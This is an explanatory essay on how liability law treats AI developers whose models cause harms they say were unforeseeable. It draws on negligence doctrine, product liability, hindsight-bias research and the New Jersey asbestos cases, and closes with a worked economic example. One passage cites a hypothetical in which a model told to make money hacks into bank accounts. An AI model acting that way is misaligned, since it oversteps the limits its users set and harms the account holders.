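# Liability of AI developers for catastrophic harms that they say they could not foresee

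## What foreseeability does in liability law, and what could replace it

Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct injures another. In most accident cases, the party that caused the injury pays only if it was careless, and courts rarely find a party careless for failing to guard against something that no reasonable person in its position could have anticipated. Lawyers call this limit foreseeability, and it matters a good deal for artificial intelligence because developers train general-purpose models on data and cannot list beforehand everything the models will do. When such a model causes a disaster, its developer can raise the foreseeability defence, arguing that it owes nothing because nobody could have seen the disaster coming.

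Suppose a company spends eight months testing a new model. It checks for help with weapons, hacking and fraud, finds nothing alarming, and releases the model. By autumn, several hundred pharmacies and wholesalers use copies of it to order their stock. One week a supplier changes the format of its delivery notices. Each copy misreads the new notice as a duplicate and cancels the standing order for insulin. Together, the cancellations leave pharmacies in eleven states without insulin. 150 people die before anyone works out why, and their families sue. No tester, researcher or regulator had ever described such a chain of events.

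### A negligence claim, step by step

The families' first claim would probably be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States this is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case, so the details vary. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides the claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury, and the families must show that each is more likely than not.

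To hold the developer liable, a court must first find that it owed these victims a duty of care. Most courts now define the duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it. But a company owes it only to people foreseeably at risk from its activities, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). On the day the model is released, a diabetic who has never heard of it is not obviously one of those people. Choi thinks some courts might accept that a developer owes no duty to such distant victims, while others would decide the question under proximate cause.

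Breach is the question of whether the developer took reasonable care. The usual formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Write B for the cost of a precaution, P for the probability of the injury without it and L for the size of the loss. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Foreseeability is part of P, the probability of harm. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that the jury must estimate P from what the defendant should have known when making the decision, and ignore anything learned since.

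If the loss was $1.5 billion, and a slow rollout to a tenth of the customers would have cost $3 million and prevented the deaths, then the slow rollout was worth doing if the chance of the disaster exceeded 0.2 per cent, or one in 500. So the developer gains little by showing that the disaster was improbable. It has to argue that nobody could have meaningfully estimated the probability. Even then the families have an answer, because a slow rollout would also have caught many other failures, and a fair calculation counts all of them. A developer can see the sense in not releasing an untried model to everyone at once without foreseeing cancelled insulin orders. However, Choi expects courts to require familiarity with common techniques but not with cutting-edge research, so a precaution that existed only in last month's papers would carry less weight.

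Under the "but for" test, a developer's carelessness is a factual cause of deaths only if they would not have happened without it. Foreseeability plays no part, because the test is applied afterwards, with all the facts known. The test can still protect a careless developer. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, describes a 1918 case, *City of Piqua v. Morris*, in which the defendant had neglected its flood measures, but the flood was so severe that proper measures would also have failed. Similarly, if a developer's only carelessness was skipping a ninth month of testing for hacking, and that testing would not have prevented the deaths, then skipping it did not cause them.

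Foreseeability also matters for proximate cause, the rule that cuts off liability for consequences too remote from the careless act. Ben-Shahar's example is *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lawful speed the car would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speed was a factual cause. But speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on streetcars, and the court refused to treat it as the legal cause. AI developers will have several arguments of this kind. Choi considers a developer's argument fairly strong if somebody else retrained the model and changed its behaviour, weaker if a user hijacked it with malicious prompts, and poor if the developer claims that the model itself was an independent actor. The exact manner of the injury does not matter so long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature.

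The last element of negligence is damage. Deaths qualify, but a pharmacy that lost only profits would usually recover nothing, because most courts reject negligence claims for purely economic loss.

If a court finds that a developer owed no duty of care, the case ends before anyone examines the developer's testing. Abungu (2026) therefore proposes that courts decide duty in AI cases by clear categories that favour plaintiffs, and examine the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause.

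### Defective products and abnormally dangerous activities

The families could also sue under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is present in every unit, and the plaintiff typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

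The wording about designs and warnings follows a 1998 Restatement, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements are not statutes, but courts often follow them. For several decades before 1998, strict liability, which applies even to a defendant that took all reasonable care, also covered design defects. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that the 1998 text replaced this with a test that weighs risk against utility and is closer to negligence.

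The insulin case is a design case, since every copy of the model worked as trained. The families would have to propose a better design and argue about which risks a developer should have foreseen, which would repeat much of the negligence dispute. But under product liability's malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff need not identify the defect if the product failed in a way that ordinarily points to one. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts bring a similar doctrine into negligence for AI models. That would help families who can prove what the model did but cannot identify what in its training caused it.

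The law is also unsettled on whether a model is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and the most common answer was that software outside a physical device is not a product. In *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis (2026) drafts a state law that would declare the most capable models products and their developers manufacturers. The draft also lists factors for deciding whether a model is defective, so plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect.

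Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, with blasting as the classic example, but it still requires a foreseeable risk. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage.

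The law school's teaching notes illustrate the test with a farmer who burns straw off his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about 10 per cent of the time. One day the wind picks up unexpectedly and the fire reaches his neighbour. The farmer could not have predicted that wind, but he could have known the escape rate, which is what matters for the first requirement. He therefore had to be able to foresee the danger of the activity as a whole rather than the particular accident.

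No AI developer can cite an escape rate. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability fits AI because its developers admit they do not know what good or harm it can do. That admission is hard to read as proof of a foreseeable and highly significant risk. A developer with eight months of clean test results will say that the risk it could foresee was small.

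The common-usage requirement also causes problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that few firms build frontier models, which favours the plaintiff. But very many people use them, and a court might decide that use is the relevant activity. Shavell (2024) calls the requirement a serious policy mistake because it excludes every common dangerous activity from strict liability.

Courts are slow to add to the list. Notes on jury instructions from Illinois Courts cite a 1989 federal decision that even making PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, did not qualify. Courts also tend not to impose this kind of strict liability on a maker that has sold a dangerous product and no longer controls it. The American Law Institute announced a project on AI liability in 2024, described in its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, but has not finished it.

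### Four ways the defence can fail

A developer that says "nobody could have foreseen this" can lose in four quite different ways.

1. The court describes the harm broadly. Nobody foresaw cancelled insulin orders after a change in delivery notices, but plenty of people foresaw that many copies of one model might make the same mistake at once.
2. The law imputes later knowledge to the defendant. New Jersey's highest court did this to asbestos makers in its *Beshada* ruling of 1982.
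3. A statute makes foresight irrelevant. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm.
4. A regulator acts without proving fault. An agency might order the ordering model out of pharmacies because it is dangerous now, whatever anyone knew in the spring.

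A court can adopt the broad description without any new law, so it is the most immediate threat to a developer. Abungu calls the choice of description an "abstraction choice". Choi's rule about the general nature of the harm leaves the court to decide how general the description should be. Everything is foreseeable if the description is "software causes harm", and nothing is if it includes the delivery notices. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable", and observe that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair, which can also protect a developer.

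Developers' public warnings have weakened their own claim that they could not foresee these harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings about misuse, including the companies' own, to count as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. In one of their hypotheticals, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which they call "at least arguably" foreseeable to the developer. The reasoning about warnings should also apply to accidents that no user intended, at least where the warnings describe that general kind of failure.

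Imputing later knowledge instead changes the date at which the court measures what the developer knew. Legislatures can also fix that date in the maker's favour. The European Union's product liability rules contain a development risk defence for defects that the science of the time could not reveal.

### Hindsight as a rule and hindsight as an error

A hindsight standard is a rule that judges a decision by what people know at the time of trial. Courts and legislatures adopt it on purpose, so a jury applying it can properly use what came out after the accident. Hindsight bias, by contrast, is the mistake of thinking an outcome was easier to predict than it was because you know it happened. The bias matters most under negligence, where the jury has instructions to ignore the outcome.

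Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect of hindsight with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students heard about half an hour of testimony about a city deciding whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when the river is usually frozen. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the operator is worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeds 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood. A second heard it as a trial after a flood, and the judge told them to use only the information that the city had when it decided. A third heard the same trial with added warnings to think about how events could have turned out differently.

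The planners and the mock jurors saw nearly identical evidence. In the planning hearing, 24 per cent (6 of 25) chose to hire the operator, but in the ordinary trial 57.7 per cent (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one. The warnings made almost no difference, as 56.0 per cent (14 of 25) of the jurors who received them still held the city liable.

This was a small study of students who did not deliberate together. The jurors also received no instruction on the burden of proof, and such an instruction might have helped the city. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some participants may have picked a verdict first and then a probability to match, since the estimates cluster on either side of 10 per cent. They also raise the possibility that the planners, not the jurors, were wrong, because people underestimate the chance of events that have not happened yet. An AI developer's confident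 estimate of risk before release could be too low for the same reason.

In a later, larger study, *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier, and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. Some participants read that the season stayed dry, and others that a sudden downpour killed a worker and his two children. Those who read the fatal version rated the flood as more probable and the farmer as more negligent. When a separate group saw both versions side by side, about four in five gave the two farmers the same negligence rating, and about as many gave near-identical probabilities. Most people, then, think the outcome should not affect these judgments, but it does affect them when they see only one outcome.

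Hindsight bias affects professional judges too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Judges who knew that a harm had happened considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Knowing the outcome made no significant difference when judges were asked whether some harm in general was foreseeable. The researchers suspect that the vague wording of that question may explain this, so the result is weak evidence that broad descriptions protect against the bias.

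Attempts to replicate the basic hindsight effect have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment that started the field. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Kneer and Skoczeń's evidence bears more directly on negligence verdicts, which these three studies did not test.

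Remedies for hindsight bias are harder to find. According to JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight*, the research behind Conklin's *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022) found that a warning before the evidence reduced the bias significantly. But Kamin and Rachlinski's third group also heard a mild warning at the start, and it had no effect. Kneer and Skoczeń got the best results by having an expert tell participants how probable the harm had been beforehand. An expert can estimate that probability for a river from its flood records, but no expert has such a figure for a failure that nobody had described. The most promising remedy is therefore unavailable in the cases where an AI developer would most want it.

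However, jurors can sometimes reason correctly from the outcome, which *Hindsight Evidence* treats as possible evidence of how risky a decision was. Suppose a model had either a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the two figures looked equally likely before release. After a disaster, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the higher figure. A juror who now thinks the model was dangerous is reasoning correctly, but makes a mistake if they then assume that the developer should have known which figure was right.

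Ben-Shahar argues that when courts make errors in applying a negligence rule, the rule contains an element of strict liability, because careful defendants sometimes pay damages, and that this affects incentives. If the errors all favour liability, developers have reason to spend more on precautions than Hand's formula would justify, or to drop some useful activities. Even if a developer defeats every proposal for a hindsight standard, juries could still apply a weaker version of one.

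### Damages to victims, fines and orders

The claims of the insulin victims' families fall under civil liability, in which victims sue and a defendant that loses pays them damages. Under regulatory liability, a government agency fines the developer or orders it to correct, restrict or withdraw a model. The fine does not normally go to the victims.

Regulation can also act earlier than liability. In Choi's example, the police can ticket a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, but there is no negligence claim without an injury. Similarly, an agency can penalise a company for a missing safety test before anyone is hurt, while the families have no case until someone is. Even then, a final judgment can take years, and they cannot collect more than the company has. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they could have only one, partly for these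 reasons.

Foreseeability matters less in regulation. An agency can order a developer to withdraw a model because of what the model may do next, without deciding what the developer should have known at release. A statute may impose fines for a missed test, a late report or a failure of care. If the fine is for a failure of care, the developer may again be able to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

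An agency's findings can also be used in a civil trial. If the developer broke a safety rule meant to prevent this sort of harm, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Obeying every rule helps the developer less, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless the legislature has said otherwise.

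## Asbestos in New Jersey: a court refuses the defence that the danger was unknowable

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) is the best-known American attempt to treat a manufacturer as if it had known at the time of sale what was learned only later. The case combined six lawsuits over 59 workers, some of whom had first handled asbestos in the 1930s. The workers or their survivors blamed asbestos for asbestosis, which scars the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. These diseases take decades to appear, so the suits came long after the sales. The workers' main claim was that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s.

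The manufacturers replied that when they sold asbestos, nobody knew or could have known that it was dangerous. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. The workers asked the trial judge to bar the manufacturers from using it against the strict liability claim, but he refused. In his view, the law presumed that a manufacturer knew of the danger, but the manufacturer could rebut this presumption by proving that the danger was unknowable at the time.

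All six judges who heard the appeal disagreed with him. For the purposes of the motion, they assumed that the manufacturers' account was true and that doctors had been unaware of the danger, and they held that this was no defence. They did not decide what the manufacturers had known.

### What it means to impute knowledge

The New Jersey Supreme Court relied on a test from two law school deans, Wade and Keeton. Wade assumes that the seller knew about the danger, then asks whether it was negligent to sell the product in that condition. Keeton would hold the seller liable if the product exposed people to a risk that was in fact unreasonable, whatever excuse the seller had for not knowing. In a footnote, the court admits that imputing this knowledge to the seller is a legal fiction, and another way of saying that the seller's knowledge is irrelevant.

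This standard judges sellers with hindsight, but it does not make them liable for every injury. Rabies vaccine can do serious harm, and a seller who knew everything about it would still be right to sell it, because untreated rabies kills. Selling asbestos without a warning fails the test because a warning costs almost nothing. The court compared warnings to seatbelts. A car without seatbelts does more good than harm, but it is still unsafe because seatbelts would make it safer without making it less useful.

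In the insulin case, the test would assume the developer knew that a new format for delivery notices could make every copy of the model cancel its orders. No reasonable developer who knew this would have released the model without at least a check on mass cancellations. Once somebody has described them, most failures look like ones a reasonable developer would have guarded against. In Hand's formula, hindsight can raise P, the probability of the harm, and it also lowers B, the burden of the precaution, because the developer only has to fix this failure rather than search for it among thousands of possible ones.

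The court expressly left open, however, whether a manufacturer could still use the state-of-the-art defence when the complaint was about a missing safety device. An AI developer could therefore argue that nobody yet knew how to train such a failure out of a model, even if the danger itself was known. That argument would help little if the developer could have told customers to have a person approve large cancellations.

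### Whether the court's reasons hold up

The court argued that its rule would spread the cost of injuries. Manufacturers can buy insurance and add the premium to the price, so that those who profit from a product and those who use it share the cost. The manufacturers answered that nobody can put a price on a hazard nobody has predicted, and that premiums would rise for everyone. The court saw "some truth" in this but thought spreading the cost was better than leaving all of it with the victims.

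Wade himself was unconvinced. He asked how insurers could calculate a premium for an unknowable hazard, and whether they would sell the insurance at all, in a passage quoted by Panelli (1991) for California's Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*. The long delay between sale and lawsuit in the asbestos cases makes this problem worse. A company that sold insulation cheaply in 1940 could not charge those customers more in 1982, so the cost would fall on later customers, shareholders and insurers, who may have had nothing to do with the sale. The court's argument works better for products not yet sold, provided that insurers can make some estimate of the risk.

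Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog article strongly critical of the ruling, objects that the court overlooked the employers. Of the 59 workers, 57 were exposed to asbestos while working for three large companies, which could have provided ventilation, respirators and training. Workers' compensation was also available to spread some of the loss. This is a fair criticism of a rule that treats every case as a dispute between a manufacturer and a helpless consumer. But it is hard to reconcile with the state-of-the-art defence, since an employer could hardly protect its workers from a danger that nobody could discover.

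The court's argument about safety research is stronger. It pointed out that what anyone knows about an industry's products depends partly on the industry's own spending on research, whereas the manufacturers had treated scientific knowledge as something that comes from outside. If ignorance is a defence, a company may benefit from doing little research. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to frontier AI, where the developer has the model, the computers to test it and the records of how customers use it.

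Even so, the argument only covers dangers that more research would have found. If no affordable research could have revealed a danger, making the manufacturer pay for it cannot have improved its research, although it may have affected how much of the product it sold. The rule might also encourage useless warnings. Schachtman Law complains that it creates an incentive to give vague, overly broad ones, and an AI developer could easily write "this model may behave unexpectedly" on everything it sells.

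The court's remaining reason was that juries should not have to decide what was knowable. A danger counts as knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the tests of the day, even if none did. Each side would need experts in the history of science to speculate about what could have been discovered. If the industry had spent too little on research, the experts would also have to work out what it would have known had it spent enough. The court doubted that jurors would understand the question, and feared that they would instead ask whether the manufacturers were to blame.

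Those difficulties are real, but the ruling removed fewer of them than the court hoped. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville* (1986), the same court let asbestos victims seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. To get them, victims had to prove what the manufacturer knew. Weis (1987) remarked in the federal appeal ruling *In Re Asbestos Litigation* that this brought back the evidence *Beshada* had excluded. A victim could avoid this by asking only for compensation, but Weis suspected that few would.

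### Johns-Manville's bankruptcy and the victims' trust

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, seven weeks after the ruling. The company already faced about 16,500 asbestos suits across the country and expected many more, so it would be wrong to blame the ruling for the filing. It was still a working business, and it used bankruptcy to deal with claims both from people who were already ill and from people who had not yet fallen ill.

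Under the reorganisation plan, a trust took over the asbestos claims, and the company gave it cash, shares and a part of future profits. The trust began work in 1988, but by 1990 it did not have enough money to cover the claims and had to stop most payments. When it resumed payments under a 1995 settlement, it paid 10 per cent of the value it assigned to each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5 per cent. The rate has since changed again but has not returned to 10 per cent.

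Many victims also collected from other manufacturers, so these percentages do not measure their total compensation. Even so, they show how little a generous liability rule can do once a company owes more than it has. In its plan for spreading losses, the court assumed that manufacturers would have enough insurance or money to pay, and it made no provision for one that ran out of both. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe could also run out of both.

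### The retreat from *Beshada*

The New Jersey court changed direction within two years, in a case about a drug's side effect. Carol Ann Feldman was born in 1960, and her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times before the end of 1963. The drug turned her teeth grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said it had not known about this side effect when it issued its literature for doctors, and a jury found for the company.

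In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, Schreiber (1984) wrote for a unanimous court that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably available information. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing", he added. The court confined *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case but did not overrule it. Legal scholars, including Wade, had harshly attacked the earlier ruling.

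Lederle still lost the appeal. By November 1962 it had proposed a warning about tooth discoloration to the federal drug regulator, but it went on selling Declomycin without one until December 1963. The court ordered a new trial because there was overwhelming evidence that Lederle knew about the problem for at least the last year the child took the drug.

Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer must also keep up with the science as an expert would, and may have to run its own tests. A substantial number of complaints from doctors or customers can be enough to alert it to a danger. If it learns of a danger after the sale, it may have to tell the people who already have the product. In ordinary negligence law, the victim has to prove what the defendant should have known, but Schreiber put that burden on the manufacturer because it knows the field best and often does its own testing.

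That last change could matter a great deal in an AI case. The families in the insulin case would have trouble finding out what the developer had found in eight months of internal testing. Under *Feldman*, the developer would have to show that the danger was not reasonably discoverable, and a gap in its test records would count against it.

A month after *Feldman*, the asbestos manufacturer Owens-Illinois asked to use the defence that drug companies now had. A trial judge refused, and in December 1984 the state's highest court confirmed that *Beshada* applied to all pending asbestos cases. Asbestos manufacturers then complained in federal court that New Jersey was denying them equal protection under the US Constitution.

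The asbestos companies lost in 1986 by eight votes to six. Judge Bissell wrote for the majority that asbestos cases were unlike other product cases because thousands of people had encountered many companies' products decades earlier, and what each company knew would differ widely. One dissenter in *In Re Asbestos Litigation* saw little justification in this beyond expedience. The appeal court upheld the rule the next year. Judge Weis thought that New Jersey's reasons might be "weak and ill-advised", but a state rule of this kind only has to be rational to survive. He noted that the legislature could have reversed *Beshada*, and that a bill to do so had died in committee.

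### California and the other states

California's highest court considered the same question in 1991. Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, often near people installing or removing asbestos insulation, and said this had damaged his lungs. The court ruled that manufacturers could present evidence that the danger was unknowable when they sold their products. Justice Panelli wrote that otherwise a manufacturer would become the "virtual insurer" of its product's safe use. He also repeated a concern the court had raised in an earlier drug case, that companies might stop developing new products if later science could make them liable.

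The California rule is still stricter than negligence. Suppose a manufacturer's own tests find no danger but published research by others does. A jury might think it reasonable for the company to trust its own tests, and that would defeat a negligence claim. Under *Anderson*, trusting its own tests is no defence, because the court measures the warning against the best scientific knowledge available at the time. An AI developer whose own tests found no danger could therefore be liable for a failure that outside researchers had already demonstrated.

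Keeton had thought that liability could not stop at this point. He asked why a company that must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered should escape paying for an equally great danger that nobody could have discovered. The California court answered that a company cannot warn of a danger that nobody could know about. That is a good answer to whether the company should have warned, but a weaker one to New Jersey's question of who should bear the loss.

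The majority also did not decide whether the state-of-the-art defence applies when a plaintiff claims that a product's design was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. In a separate opinion, Justice Broussard pointed out that a Californian plaintiff can sometimes call a design defective on that ground alone, and that what the manufacturer could have known may then be irrelevant. His example was a 1985 case about toxic shock syndrome from tampons. A pharmacist might similarly say that nobody expects ordering software to cancel the insulin because a form has changed.

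The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement takes the same approach as *Feldman* and *Anderson*. Under its commentary, courts judge designs and warnings by the knowledge that was reasonably attainable when the seller distributed the product, which rules out the hindsight test.

Few states still allow that test. Panelli counted decisions from Louisiana, Missouri, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington that made the seller's reason for not warning irrelevant, and also mentioned a group of Hawaiian asbestos rulings. But Missouri and Louisiana passed statutes in the late 1980s that gave manufacturers a defence for unknowable dangers. The highest court of Massachusetts, which had cited *Beshada* with approval in 1984, abandoned its own hindsight rule in 1998. The test survives most clearly in Hawaii and, at least for asbestos, in New Jersey, where the state Supreme Court restated the *Beshada*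 rule in 2020. Pennsylvania and Washington are harder to classify because of later decisions and statutes.

### How much the industry knew

The danger of asbestos was probably knowable, although *Beshada* is usually taught as a case about an unknowable danger. In 1981, a federal judge in Texas concluded that the industry could be charged with knowledge of the danger from the mid-1930s. The manufacturers maintained that before the 1960s doctors thought only workers in asbestos textile mills were at risk, because those workers breathed far more dust than people who handled insulation in places like shipyards.

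In *Fischer*, the New Jersey court examined the evidence it had not needed in 1982. Weis and his colleague Judge Becker describe its findings. Asbestos workers were filing claims against at least one manufacturer by 1933. Eleven scientific articles between 1936 and 1941 documented grave lung hazards and discussed ways to protect workers. A doctor who started work in 1944 testified that he regularly saw employees with asbestosis and often recommended moving them to jobs away from the dust. The court concluded that at least one company, Johns-Manville, had known about the hazards in the 1930s.

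Schachtman Law, however, describes two New Jersey trials in which asbestos plaintiffs gave up the benefit of *Beshada* and tried to prove negligence instead. Both juries found for the manufacturers. The article does not name the cases, and two verdicts are weak evidence about an industry with many companies and products. But they make it plausible that some manufacturers, at some dates, had a real argument that the danger of insulation was unknowable, even if Johns-Manville had none.

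In *Beshada*, the New Jersey court announced a rule for unknowable dangers although nobody had proved that the danger of asbestos was unknowable. In *Feldman*, the company's claim of ignorance was more believable, at least for the early years, and the court would not apply the rule. The court also noted that information outside the scientific literature might have alerted the asbestos manufacturers early on. *Beshada* probably survived for asbestos largely because judges did not believe the manufacturers' claim of ignorance. It is therefore a weak precedent for treating an AI developer as if it knew what nobody could have known, but a better one for refusing to hear the defence from an industry that had been warned.

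Becker thought New Jersey's judges had settled once and for all that the whole industry could have known about the danger, and that they did not want to hear the argument again in every trial. In his view, it was enough that one company had actually known, because the others could have discovered the same thing. Federal judges in Texas had tried a similar shortcut, but an appeal court stopped them because it thought fairness to the defendants mattered more than saving time. If a court hearing an AI case took Becker's view, a developer could lose its foreseeability defence because of what a rival had found in testing.

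## One model release under five liability rules: a worked example

New Jersey's judges ruled against the asbestos manufacturers decades after the sales, too late for any rule to change how careful the companies had been. A developer about to release an AI model can still respond to the liability rule it expects. The invented example in this section shows how much the developer's choice could depend on that rule.

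Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the developer releases the model with the flaw, the flaw will cause $50 billion of harm. Further testing would cost $300 million and would have a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Fixing a known flaw costs almost nothing.

Without the testing, the expected harm is 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion. Testing cuts the chance of releasing a flawed model to 0.8 per cent, and the expected harm to $400 million. It prevents $600 million of expected harm and costs $300 million, so it is worth doing. In Hand's formula, B is $300 million, and P × L is $600 million if we count only the harm that testing would prevent.

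To isolate the effect of liability, the calculations assume that the developer knows these figures, cares only about its expected profit, and always faces a lawsuit if the flaw causes harm. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and many of their staff would be horrified to hurt anyone, so they would probably test more than the example suggests.

### Negligence with and without the foreseeability defence

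Under the first rule, the courts apply negligence and treat the flaw as unforeseeable, so the developer owes nothing whether or not it tests. Testing would cost it $300 million and save it nothing, so it releases the model untested, and the public bears an expected loss of $1 billion.

This developer knows that there is a 2 per cent chance of some disastrous flaw but cannot foresee what the flaw will be. Whether it can use the foreseeability defence therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the harm, which Abungu called the abstraction choice.

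If the court describes the harm broadly, the defence fails, and the court must then decide how much testing a reasonable developer would have done. Suppose it decides correctly. The developer will then do that testing, because it costs $300 million and skipping it would mean expecting to pay $1 billion in damages. A developer that has done the testing owes no damages, even if the testing missed the flaw.

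The victims still have to prove that the testing would probably have prevented their injuries. With a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw, they can just about do so. If the chance were only 40 per cent, the testing would still be worth doing, since it would save an expected $400 million at a cost of $300 million. But the victims could not prove that it would probably have prevented their injuries, so a developer that skipped it might owe nothing.

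Ben-Shahar describes this problem with all-or-nothing proof and one remedy, which is to make injurers pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. The developer would then owe 40 per cent of $50 billion, and an expected bill of $400 million would be enough to make it test. AI cases may allow a simpler remedy, because the developer usually still has the model and experts could run the skipped tests after the disaster to see whether they find the flaw.

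### Strict liability when the developer can pay

Some recent American bills would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI harm. Assume for now that the developer has at least $50 billion. It expects to pay $1 billion if it doesn't test and $700 million if it does ($300 million for the testing and $400 million for the expected harm that remains). So it tests, as it would under a negligence rule if the court judged the testing correctly.

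The main difference is who bears the remaining $400 million. If the testing missed a flaw, its victims would recover nothing under negligence, but the developer would have to compensate them under strict liability.

Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply. To apply negligence correctly, a court has to estimate the chance of a flaw, the cost of testing and how often testing would succeed. Under strict liability, it only has to establish the cause and size of the harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil relies on this point in his defence of strict liability for AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that negligence only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices. A developer that had to pay for the harm even if it followed those practices would have good reason to use newer methods too.

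### Strict liability when the developer has $10 billion

Now suppose the developer has only $10 billion. The flaw would still do $50 billion of harm, but the developer cannot lose more than it has. Without testing, it expects to lose 2 per cent of $10 billion, or $200 million. Testing reduces this to $80 million. Testing would therefore cost $300 million and reduce the developer's expected losses by only $120 million, so it does not test.

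Liability creates weaker incentives to avoid a harm when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may also spend too little on safety if it does.

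Testing lowers the chance of disaster by 1.2 percentage points, so it pays only for a developer with more than $25 billion to lose. This threshold stays the same however bad the disaster is. If the flaw would cause $1 trillion of harm, testing would prevent $12 billion in expected harm, but a developer with $10 billion to lose would still save only $120 million.

Shavell also found that negligence still gives an incentive to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer can escape liability by testing, while under strict liability testing only makes it less likely that it will have to pay. In this example, the wealth threshold for testing under negligence is $15 billion, because 2 per cent of $15 billion is $300 million. A developer with $20 billion would therefore test under negligence but not under strict liability, and one with $10 billion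 would not test under either.

This result depends on whether precautions take effort, as Shavell assumed, or money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, injurers take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. That does not happen here. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the $300 million it spent on testing anyway, which makes testing slightly cheaper and lowers the strict liability threshold from $25 billion to $24.8 billion. The negligence threshold remains $15 billion.

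Insurance could cover the missing $40 billion, but the developer would have no reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover on the untested model would be $1 billion, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that a company in this position never buys insurance if it cares only about its average return. A company that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are large enough.

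Weil suggests that legislatures make insurance compulsory and require more coverage for more dangerous models. This works well if insurers can check whether a developer has tested its model. A developer that tested would then pay a premium of $400 million instead of $1 billion, and that saving is more than enough to make it test. But if insurers cannot check, testing would not lower the premium, and the developer would have even less incentive to test than it had without insurance.

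*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes this distinction between insurers that can observe care and insurers that cannot. Shavell also warns that minimum asset requirements may exclude companies with few assets from activities they ought to be able to pursue. A law that let only companies with more than $25 billion release models would solve the testing problem here but would also keep out smaller companies whose models are safe.

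### Punitive damages after a near miss

Because no one could pay for a large enough catastrophe, Weil also proposes making a developer pay for having risked one when a smaller accident reveals the risk. In such a near-miss case, the jury would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

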